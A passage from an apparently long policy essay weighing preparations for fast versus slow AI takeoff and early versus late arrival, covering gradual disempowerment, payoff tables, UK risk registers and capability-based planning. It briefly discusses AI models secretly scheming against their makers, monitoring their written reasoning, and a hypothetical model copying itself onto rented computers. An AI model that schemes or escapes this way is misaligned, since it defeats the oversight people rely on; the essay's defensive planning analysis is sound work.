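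Limits on who may build or publish models, by contrast, could hold back safety research in a slow takeoff. In the earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees have the deep access that safety research needs. A ten-year takeoff would then mean ten years without much outside research.

Safety methods that work the first time seem to be the best example in support of the strong version. In a fast takeoff, developers might have to trust a method on an AI far more capable than any they had tested it on. In a slow one, they could test it on slightly better systems each year and correct their mistakes. A method that works the first time should also work when there is time for corrections. But researchers who develop it now may be wrong about what the AI will be like, and years of testing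 might produce a cheaper method that works just as well. Even AI that does what its developers intend can also do harm if people use it badly.

People who expect fast change and people who expect slow change agree on some of the preparation. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the *AI 2027* forecasters joined Narayanan and Kapoor to list their shared views. Both groups support alignment research, independent audits and whistleblower protection, and oppose letting current AI control critical systems. They also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

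But they disagree about how much alignment research matters. The forecasters consider it extremely important for AI that matches top humans, because they expect other ways of controlling AI to fail as it becomes superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor trust those other methods more. So people can support the same measures and still want very different budgets for them.

Checks on concentrated power come closest to satisfying the strong version. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and restricting AI-assisted power grabs while almost everyone still agrees that nobody should be able to make one. There would be no time to do this later in a fast takeoff, and although there would be time in a slow one, the people gaining power would resist. However, these checks conflict with other preparations for a fast takeoff. Emergency powers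 would put a few officials in charge of AI, and so would merging the leading companies into a single project, which some people propose to stop them from racing.

Labour policy is mostly for slow takeoffs. A three-month takeoff would be over when a retraining course had hardly started. An emergency income for everyone would help in either case, but in a slow takeoff people would also need schools and training for years. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms and workers have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace. If a government also cut training because it expected a fast takeoff, and the takeoff then lasted twenty years, many people would lack skills that were still useful.

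### What a slow takeoff adds

A slow takeoff would probably leave many companies and countries with powerful AI at once. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect developers to license copies and competitors to catch up. They see advantages in this, since the balance of power would change less and the failure of one AI would be less likely to be catastrophic. But a plan for watching two or three companies during a few critical months would be little help with dozens of companies over a decade. Careful developers would also have to keep their AI safe for years while competing with careless ones.

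Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that doesn't require an AI to seize power or a sudden jump in ability. They start from the fact that economies and governments currently need people. About 60% of US GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so companies do well mainly by making things that people want. Governments need people to pay taxes and staff the police, the courts and the civil service. This dependence gives ordinary people influence even when they aren't voting or protesting.

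If AI does nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, the influence disappears. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, just as governments with other sources of revenue often listen less to taxpayers. People might stay fairly rich but lose control over what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities. All of this could happen even if every AI followed its instructions.

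The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can afford food, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden from the economy to the state.

Preparations for a fast takeoff do little about gradual loss of control. The power to shut down a rogue AI doesn't help if no AI has gone rogue. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) explains that gradual loss of control has no single culprit or defining event, and that managing it depends in large part on how society adopts AI and whether people can meet their basic needs.

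Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose quite different measures. They want governments to track AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They also suggest limiting what AI systems can own, taxing the revenue AI generates, and making democratic processes faster and more representative. They admit that limits on AI would mostly be stopgaps, because the more a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

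It is hard to tell how likely gradual disempowerment is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. If the process takes decades, voters might notice and interrupt it while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. But many governments did eventually restrict tobacco, so that example supports both sides. The danger seems realistic enough for a planner to take seriously, which makes the strong version of the claim doubtful.

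### A payoff table

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. The invented figures below give the expected loss each programme would avoid, in billions of dollars, after allowing for the chance that no catastrophe happens and the chance that the programme doesn't work.

| Programme | If takeoff is fast | If takeoff is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-case preparation | 30 | 5 |
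| Slow-case preparation | 2 | 15 |

If the probability of a fast takeoff is q, fast-case preparation saves an average of 30q + 5(1 − q), or 5 + 25q, billion dollars. Slow-case preparation saves an average of 2q + 15(1 − q), or 15 − 13q, billion dollars. The two are equal when 38q = 10, so fast-case preparation is better only if a fast takeoff is more than about 26% likely. At 10%, fast-case preparation saves $7.5 billion and slow-case preparation saves $13.7 billion. At 50%, they save $17.5 billion and $8.5 billion respectively.

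In this example, fast-case preparation still saves $5 billion in a slow takeoff, so it isn't wasted. But a government that chose it would miss out on the other $10 billion it could have saved. People who call the work "merely early" tend to overlook this loss.

The threshold depends on how much of the fast-case work carries over. The next table changes only the $5 billion figure.

| What fast-case preparation saves in a slow takeoff | Fast-case preparation is better if the chance of a fast takeoff is above |
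|---|---|
| −5 (it does harm) | 42% |
| 0 | 35% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 14 | 3% |
| 15 | 0% |
| More than 15 | Always better |

The threshold falls to zero if preparing for a fast takeoff saves as much in a slow takeoff as preparing for a slow one does. The strong version of the claim is then true, and a fast takeoff being only a bare possibility is no reason against choosing to prepare for one. Checks on concentrated power might belong near the bottom of the table, and emergency powers could easily belong at the top.

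Preparing for a slow takeoff can also do harm in a fast one. In their first Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor favour publishing models and encouraging competition, but acknowledge that doing so could make a superintelligence harder to control. If preparing for a slow takeoff cost $10 billion in a fast one instead of saving $2 billion, the threshold in the original example would fall from 26% to 20%.

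Whether a fast takeoff is more than 26% likely depends on what counts as fast. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates that, once AI fully automates AI research, there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would squeeze in more than ten. Its model also gives roughly a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*. So the government should choose fast-case preparation if three years of progress in one is fast enough to need it, but slow-case preparation if only ten years in one is fast enough. The paper acknowledges that its estimates are guesses, but more precise ones wouldn't help a government that hadn't decided which speed it was preparing for.

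The weak version of the claim depends on the price instead. If fast-case preparation costs $8 billion and the government isn't choosing between programmes, it is worth buying when the expected saving in billions, 5 + 25q, is more than 8. This requires the probability of a fast takeoff, q, to be more than 12%. At $4 billion it would be worth buying even if a fast takeoff were impossible, because it saves $5 billion in a slow one. At $40 billion it would never be worth buying, because it saves at most $30 billion. Some preparations, such as if-then commitments that need no construction, are therefore cheap insurance, but the price of each one has to be compared with its expected saving.

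The table also treats the probability of a fast takeoff as fixed, although preparation can change it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that compulsory testing before release could slow an intelligence explosion, at least if countries agreed on it. Suppose that without preparation a fast takeoff would cost $100 billion on average and a slow one $40 billion. If preparing for a fast takeoff also lowered its probability from 20% to 10%, it would save $13.5 billion instead of $10 billion. That is more than the $12.4 billion saved by preparing for a slow takeoff when the probability of a fast one stays at 20%.

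A government can usually also split its budget between the two programmes. The best measures in each should come first, so suppose that half the budget buys two-thirds of a programme's benefit, and that the benefits of the two programmes add up. Splitting the budget then saves about $21 billion in a fast takeoff and $13 billion in a slow one. This beats either programme alone if the chance of a fast takeoff is between about 8% and 49%. At 20%, the expected saving from a split is $14.9 billion. At 60%, it is $18.1 billion, a little less than the $20 billion from preparing only for the fast case.

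## Does preparing for an early arrival of advanced AI also cover a late one?

A takeoff of any speed could begin in 2027 or in 2060, so a government that has decided how to divide its money between fast and slow takeoffs must still choose which arrival dates to prepare for. Some people think this choice is easy too, because work aimed at an early date will still be useful if advanced AI comes late.

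### Reasons to concentrate on early dates

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes this claim in a comment on a 2026 essay by Toby Ord. He gives AI roughly a 25% chance of fully automating AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. He would give early arrival more weight than even these high probabilities justify on their own.

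One reason to focus on an early arrival is that few people are ready for transformative AI in, say, 2028, so each of them matters more, as they would in a fast takeoff. Plans for 2028 are also easier to make, because the president, the leading companies and the technology will probably be much the same as now. Anyone planning for 2040 has to guess at its politics, and Nardo found that even a well-regarded forecast made in 2021 for 2026 mostly failed on politics. Greenblatt also thinks AI is more dangerous if it comes early, so there is more risk to remove.

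Finally, he expects preparation for an early arrival to "transfer pretty well" to a later one and to do little harm if AI comes late, while preparation for a late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. Another reader was sceptical of the claim about harm. AI companies reason similarly when they argue that, because powerful AI is coming soon, a careful company should build it first.

Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that switching from planning for early dates to planning for late ones is easier than the reverse. Someone who prepares for 2028 has time to make a new plan if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, but if it does arrive in 2028, it is too late for someone who was preparing for 2040 to do the same.

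How dangerous someone thinks AI is can lead them to focus on either early or late arrivals. If they think catastrophe is unlikely, they may expect most of the remaining danger to come from unusually early arrivals, and so concentrate on those. If they think catastrophe is almost certain, they may expect people to survive only if AI comes late, so it makes sense to focus on late arrivals, where their work could still help. After weighing these and other considerations, Delaney suggests aiming at the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which one thinks transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving.

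### Hedging and betting

Ord's essay recommends "broad timelines". He argues that informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with a 10% chance that it comes within 3 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 100.

Even forecasters known for short timelines usually spread their probability over many years. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. But he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance of it happening after 2050. Ord divides the same forecast by US presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would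 have a 65% chance of being wrong.

Ord warns officials not to treat this uncertainty as permission to pick the date they like. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't, even though the experts think it probably won't. Officials also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until transformative AI is almost here.

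Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge, which means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for it. Betting means acting as if advanced AI will arrive early. To use invented figures, a funder that sees a 20% chance of arrival within five years is hedging if it spends 35% of its budget on that possibility, and betting if it spends 95%. Ord suspects that people already working on AI risk may have drifted from hedging into betting, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to know what they are all working on.

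His example of a slow project is a book. He reckons a book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the planning, writing, publishing and reading. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five. If the book is worthless in that case and keeps its full value otherwise, its expected value is 80% of what it would be if AI timelines were no concern.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks it is too late to write books, but it doesn't settle whether to write one. Suppose the book is worth 100 if it comes out in time, so its expected value is 80. If a quicker project is worth 50 whether AI comes early or late, the book is better. But if so few people are ready for an early arrival that the quicker project is worth 250 in that case, its expected value is 0.2 × 250 + 0.8 × 50, or 90, and the quicker project is better. Ord acknowledges this effect and says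 it is sometimes larger than the chance of being too late. He guesses that someone whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

The answer also depends on whose forecast is right. If Greenblatt is right that there is a 50% chance of automated AI research within five years, the book might keep only about half its value. The 30th percentile that Delaney recommends falls between 2031 and 2038 on Ord's forecast, which leaves time for many slow projects.

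### A rough model of three dates

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, questions whether early dates deserve extra weight. It considers three dates for the full automation of AI research: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably achieves this first, and there are no binding international agreements. By 2035, other companies may have overtaken the current leaders, and China may have overtaken the United States. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to be ahead.

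The note sets aside how likely each date is and asks how much good people could do if AI came then. It distinguishes two kinds of work. The first is preventing an AI takeover, and its value is

(reduction in the risk of takeover) × (value of the future if AI doesn't take over)

The second is improving the future in other ways, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Its value is

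(improvement in the future) × (chance that AI doesn't take over)

People who prefer early dates usually talk about the reduction in risk. But preventing an AI takeover achieves less if the world then falls under a dictator, so it also matters how good the future would be without a takeover. To estimate this, Taylor and MacAskill each gave probabilities for four things that a very good future would need. Each probability assumes that AI hasn't taken over and that the conditions in the rows above hold. Taylor's figure comes first in each cell.

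| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered disease | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough of the people with power have good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and cooperate | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
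| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

The note gives Taylor's last product as 0.14, but her figures multiply to 0.16.

Taylor's products are about four or five times as large as MacAskill's, but both find 2035 to be the best arrival date. Forethought concludes that the future is worth 30–50% more if AI comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. A later date gives institutions longer to prepare and probably brings a slower takeoff, but by 2045 the greater influence of authoritarian governments outweighs these advantages.

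Taylor and MacAskill emphasise that their model is rough. They call some of their numbers "illegible guesses" and say they could easily have ranked 2027 best on a different day. Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the rows about values and reflection, which are the hardest to estimate. On the first two rows alone, 2035 is only 4–6% better. A government that mainly wants to avoid tyranny and mass death could reasonably consider only those two rows and treat the dates as almost equally good.

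If the 30–50% figure is right, people trying to prevent a takeover should aim at 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by at least 30–50% more in that case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027. With more time they could build organisations and train people, and a slower takeoff might let them hire many AI researchers. Forethought therefore advises funders to aim closer to 2035. It tentatively advises people who want to improve the future in other ways to aim at dates like 2045, because by then the world is more likely to survive the arrival of AI and benefit from their work.

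A planner also has to account for how likely each arrival date is. If someone thinks arrival around 2035 is twice as likely as arrival by the end of 2027, work that helps only with a 2027 arrival has to reduce the risk by 2.6 to 3 times as much as work aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable.

People also disagree about whether a late arrival would bring a slower takeoff. Forethought expects it to, partly because the same difficulties that delay AI would also slow its improvement. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the opposite argument, which OpenAI's leaders relied on in 2023. If AI came soon, only a few companies would need to agree to go slowly, and a new system would have less spare computing power to use all at once. If it came late, a single software improvement might suddenly make a huge stock of chips far more useful. The point about agreement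 has weakened since 2023, when the leading companies were all Western. But if the point about spare computing power is right, takeoff could be more sudden after a late arrival, and people who had prepared for 2027 might find their methods too slow.

### What an early plan leaves out

A concrete plan makes the claim about transfer easier to judge. In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published one for an AI company that expects to automate its top researchers by 2027 and will accept a delay of no more than three months. He assumes no major breakthrough in alignment before then.

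Hobbhahn sets two minimum goals. The first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be secretly working against its makers, and the model's weights and the company's most important research secrets must be safe from theft. To meet the first goal, he wants companies to keep building models that reason in words people can read, and to use simpler programs to check that reasoning for signs of trouble. He also wants safeguards that would hold even if the model were scheming and its reasoning showed no sign of it.

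Some of this preparation would carry over to 2040. Better protection against theft would still be useful, as would experience running AI systems that might be untrustworthy. Monitoring written reasoning might not carry over, because future AI might not reason in words.

The greater loss comes from what the plan leaves out. Hobbhahn gives low priority to basic research, such as working out what goes on inside a neural network, because he considers it too risky a bet on such a short schedule. He would like companies to have a safety culture as strict as any in the military, but doubts that they could build one in time. He also assumes that governments won't react quickly enough to help. These choices are sensible if advanced AI arrives in 2027, but if it arrives in 2040, people who followed the plan will have neglected the work that most needed the extra thirteen years.

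Greenblatt therefore seems right that work aimed at an early arrival transfers better to a late one than the other way round. A ten-year research programme is nearly useless if AI arrives in its second year, whereas a lock on a data centre still works in 2040. But this doesn't show that the early plan covers a late arrival, because it might do no harm in 2040 and still be much worse than a plan made for that date.

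### Slow projects and policies that age badly

Projects that grow are most at risk. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give part of their income to effective charities. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord thinks they have done thousands of times as much good as he could have alone. AI governance was barely a field ten years ago and now employs hundreds of people. Somebody who counted only the first three years of either project would not have thought it worthwhile.

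Forethought gives other examples of work that pays off late, such as teaching students about AI risk, helping Chinese researchers build up AI safety as a field, and supporting junior politicians who may later hold senior posts. The effective altruism community, which supplies many AI safety researchers and donors, has grown by 10–25% a year, according to the note. At those rates, a group grows to about two to six times its original size in eight years. People who stop recruiting to meet a 2027 deadline give up that growth, and they can't recover it by recruiting harder in 2034. Delaney thinks it is generally easy to switch to planning for later dates, but makes an exception for this kind of work.

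Other preparations become less useful with time or even start to do harm. Ord's example is the American controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which began in 2022. If transformative AI comes in 2028, the controls may keep China behind when it matters most. If it comes in 2035, they will have given Chinese companies a strong reason to make their own chips and thirteen years to do it, and China might end up ahead. According to Ord, White House officials considered this danger when they drafted the controls, but they were thinking about shorter timelines.

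The United States is still tightening these controls. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in November Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia because of new rules meant to stop China from using data centres abroad. The controls may not have been a mistake, because China might have built its own chip industry anyway, and slowing it down for a few years could be worth a great deal if advanced AI comes early. But their value depends heavily on when it arrives, so a government can't defend them by saying that early preparation is never wasted.

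A temporary ban on training large models could also backfire in the long run. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* points out that companies would keep accumulating computing power during the ban and could use it all at once when the ban ended.

### "AI 2027" and the cost of naming a year

People who warn about an early date also risk losing credibility if it passes and advanced AI has not arrived. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which AI takes over its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through. It reached far more people than most writing about AI risk, with almost a million visitors to the website in the first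 few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*.

The title *AI 2027* refers to the single year in which the forecasters thought AI was most likely to transform the world, though many readers took it as a prediction that this would happen in 2027. The median was later because the transformation might also take decades. In a reply to *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Kokotajlo explains that his median had moved to 2028 before publication, but too late to rewrite the story. Lifland's was 2031. A footnote on the front page mentioned the difference, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a more prominent note.

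The confusion continued anyway in January 2026, when the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that several newspapers had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. That comparison would have shown a delay even if nobody had changed their mind. Kokotajlo's forecasts did move later during 2025, so the newspapers were wrong mainly about how far they had moved.

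By November 2026 the group expected AI research to be automated in 2027 after all, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario, so anyone who had dismissed the group in January did so too soon. But if 2027 passes without anything dramatic, Ord expects many people to dismiss the forecasters, and perhaps everyone else who worries about AI, just when a later arrival would make their advice useful. Kokotajlo has said that with hindsight he would prefer the title "What Superintelligence Looks Like". One reader defended the original title, arguing that the alternatives would probably have attracted less attention.

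Psychologists have found some evidence for Ord's worry. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely disasters because they expect blame if nothing happens. In one study, 500 AI researchers worried more about being criticized for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than for warning of a likely but moderate one. The fear seems justified, since even judges and lawyers considered a warning less reasonable if the disaster didn't occur.

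Caviola and colleagues found that people blamed a mistaken warner less if the warner had said how likely the risk was. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes similar research on winter storms, in which people were more likely to trust and follow warnings that included a probability. The benefit may be smaller for AI, because someone who hears about a storm every winter has more chance to learn what a 30% warning means than someone who hears one forecast about superintelligence. Still, Ord's suggestion seems sensible. He would tell officials that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That statement would not be proved wrong if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 1 January 2028.

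### Measures that suit any date

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think people spend far too much time on timelines. They argue that if every new forecast changes someone's strategy, the strategy was too fragile. They have also seen people abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turned out to be worse. In their view, a pause is a good idea whenever advanced AI arrives, so its supporters can demand one without first settling the timeline.

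Their complaint about fragile strategies is fair, but the value of a pause depends more than they acknowledge on when AI would become dangerous. With a pause starting in 2027, people give up one year of safe progress if AI would otherwise have become dangerous in 2028, and might give up eighteen if it would have become dangerous in 2045. Campaigning for the legal power to pause makes sense for a wider range of dates than the pause itself, because a government could hold the power without using it until the danger was closer.

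Some other measures are also useful whether AI arrives early or late. Delaney thinks work on US government policy matters for almost any date, whereas policy inside AI companies matters most if AI comes very soon, and Chinese policy matters more if it comes later. Forethought points out that even research aimed at a 2027 arrival trains people who can work on other problems if AI takes longer. Such measures still have to be weighed against more specialised ones that need the same money, and the payoff table for fast and slow takeoffs applies equally to early and late dates. A programme that saves $10 billion whenever AI arrives is worse than one that saves $30 billion only if AI comes early, as long as the chance of an early arrival is more than one third.

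Different people can also prepare for different dates. Delaney suggests that staff at the leading AI companies and in important government jobs should focus on very early arrival, and school pupils on later dates, even if they all agree about the probabilities. An 18-year-old can do little about AI that arrives in 2027, but will be about 30 in 2038, Ord's median year.

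## How can governments choose preparations without agreeing on the odds?

Governments usually choose emergency preparations by estimating how likely each disaster is and how much harm it would do, then concentrating on those that score high on both. This works reasonably well for floods but less well for AI, because experts disagree about the odds by orders of magnitude. Planners have developed other methods for such cases. Some require much less agreement about likelihood, though they all require some.

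### Ranking by likelihood and impact

The British government keeps a confidential National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it, the National Risk Register. According to *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a House of Lords committee report from December 2021, the 2019 assessment covered about 130 risks. For each one, a department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which falls between the most likely outcome and the worst conceivable one. Officials then score the scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5.

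*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) says that the assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring per year, and that advanced AI poses such risks.

The government's own documents only partly support this. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published official guidance, apparently for the 2019 assessment, which does require a credible possibility within two years. But departments could generally show this in either of two ways. They could give evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year, or evidence that attackers had the intent and ability to strike and that the country was vulnerable. So a terrorist plot could qualify without meeting the numerical threshold. (The guidance also misprints 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which is a hundred times too small.)

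The two-year limit is also partly out of date. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* says that the 2022 assessment looked five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, and two years ahead for attacks. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the same periods. Neither document mentions the 1 in 100,000 threshold, so it is unclear whether it still applies.

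The threshold wouldn't exclude an AI catastrophe on most published estimates anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 0.3% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, which is roughly 1 in 1,500 per year. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% by 2100 averages about 1 in 60,000 per year, though they would presumably put most of that risk later in the century.

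The guidance also told officials to set a risk aside for later review if there was too little evidence to assess it. This is a more serious obstacle, because loss of control fits that description quite well. Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, warned the Lords committee that Britain was likely to be poorly prepared for the risks whose probability is hard to estimate.

The UK government also classes AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge like climate change, rather than an "acute" one that might need an emergency response. Its *Chronic risks analysis* assesses 26 chronic risks separately from acute ones. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control. The minister replied that the science department has its own AI risk register, which includes such scenarios (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Officials therefore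 consider loss of control, but they don't rank it alongside floods and power cuts.

Scoring extreme AI scenarios on the government's 2026 risk scale would hide large differences in likelihood and impact. Every likelihood below 0.2% gets a 1, whether it is one in 600 or one in a billion. Impact scores stop at 5, or "catastrophic", which the government already gives to a pandemic caused by an unknown disease, so human extinction couldn't score any higher. A break-even calculation requires the size of the loss, but the scale doesn't distinguish between losses above the catastrophic threshold, where the disagreement about AI begins.

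### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

Ranking risks can also leave a country unprepared even when the ranking is right. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), the committee's chair recalled being told that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths. By the time of the debate, COVID-19 had killed some 211,000 people in Britain.

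The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* found that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Health officials had relied too much on the influenza scenario and, according to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), had planned to deal with the effects of a disease rather than stop it spreading. Mengesha and colleagues add that the plans didn't anticipate infection by people without symptoms. The inquiry also said that the earlier SARS and MERS outbreaks had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, and that leaving one out of the assessments was "a fundamental error" (City AM, *Covid-19 Inquiry*).

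Officials already considered a pandemic one of the country's greatest risks, so a better estimate of the overall chance of one wouldn't have helped much. Their mistake was to plan for only one kind of pandemic. The inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios.

Governments can also prepare for consequences instead of causes. Tim Watson, a cybersecurity professor, told the Lords committee that preparing for a list of specific disasters is useful but often damages a country's general ability to cope with shocks. The UK government now says it prepares for effects that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services, by keeping stockpiles and expert response teams.

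Preparing for consequences that different disasters share would help in some AI scenarios. A hospital needs a generator whether a storm or an AI-assisted cyberattack has cut off the power. But a government that prepares only for shared consequences would probably lack the means to find and shut down thousands of copies of a computer program, because floods and pandemics don't require that.

### Robust decision making

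In 2003 Robert Lempert and two colleagues at RAND set out a method for planning under deep uncertainty, called robust decision making. A conventional planner predicts the future and then looks for the best plan for it. In robust decision making, planners start with some possible plans and look for the futures in which each would fail. The steps are roughly these:

1. The people involved list their goals, the plans they could adopt and the things they are unsure about.
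2. Analysts work out how each plan would perform in a large number of futures, often thousands, using a computer model.
3. They look for what the failures have in common. A plan might fail, for example, whenever takeoff is fast and no smaller accidents come first.
4. They change the plans to deal with these weaknesses. They often add a "signpost", which is an observation that would tell officials to change course.
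5. Officials compare what they would gain and lose under each plan, and repeat the process if none is acceptable.

Planners often compare plans by "regret", which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best available plan for the same future. The invented figures below show the losses under four plans, in billions of dollars, including the cost of the plan itself.

| Plan | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff after smaller accidents | Fast takeoff without smaller accidents | Largest regret |
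|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on existing agencies | 10 | 60 | 200 | 110 |
| Train a response team | 15 | 30 | 150 | 60 |
| Train a team and build a shutdown system now | 40 | 35 | 90 | 30 |
| Train a team and build the system at a signpost | 18 | 30 | 110 | 20 |

The signpost plan isn't the sole best plan in any of the three futures, but it is never more than $20 billion worse than the best. A government that wanted to avoid large regrets would choose it.

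Officials still have to consider likelihood when deciding whether the extra protection is worth the cost. Compared with the response team alone, the signpost plan costs $3 billion more in a slow takeoff and saves $40 billion in a fast one without smaller accidents. It is therefore better on average if that kind of fast takeoff is more than 3/40 as likely as a slow one. A minister who thinks such a fast takeoff has a 10% chance and one who thinks it has a 50% chance should both prefer the signpost plan to the team alone. They only need to agree that the chance isn't much lower than 10%.

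The method's main advantage is that people can often agree on whether a fast takeoff is likelier than a given threshold, even when they can't agree on how likely it is. It works best when the threshold is far from most people's estimates. If the threshold falls in the middle of those estimates, people will still disagree.

### Planning for capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues, writing for a taskforce at Arcadia Impact, proposed applying these ideas to AI in August 2026. They start from capability-based planning, which defence and homeland security departments already use. Planners ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, rather than which crisis is most likely.

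Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented computers. Without knowing how likely this is, planners can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers it would need to make the cloud company switch the machines off.

The first step is to collect scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes of threat and, for each, three yes-or-no questions.

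| Threat | First question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have the AI? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI already been improving itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does somebody intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised to use the AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does somebody intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised to use the AI this way? | Do only a few actors have the AI? |
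| AI and cyberattacks | Does somebody intend the outcome? | Do only a few actors have the AI? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and the aim is to find a scenario for each. This method selects scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. If several scenarios fit the same combination, the library includes the most severe. Eight scenarios for each of the four threats would make 32, but the paper puts the total at 28 in one place and 29 in another.

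The second step is to rate each capability in each scenario. A capability combines an action with a target, such as containing an AI system that people are already using. Raters make five judgments:

- **A**, applicable: does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- **D**, deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time?
- **N**, necessary: would the response fail without it because nothing else could take its place?
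- **E**, effectiveness: from 1 for no noticeable effect to 3 for changing the course of the crisis.
- **X**, externalities: from 1 if the only costs are money and effort to 3 for severe harm, such as damage that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the danger.

Each scenario also has a severity, S, which is 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for an existential one.

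Finally, the government chooses a decision rule. Each rule sets conditions, and a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets them.

| Rule | Conditions | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2 | Capabilities that help without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | E = 3 and X ≤ 2 | Capabilities that can change the course of a crisis |
| Do no harm | E ≥ 2 and X = 1 | Capabilities that help and cost only money and effort |
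| No substitute | N and E ≥ 2 | Capabilities whose absence would ruin the response |
| Tail insurance | N, E ≥ 2 and S = 3 | The same, but only for existential scenarios |

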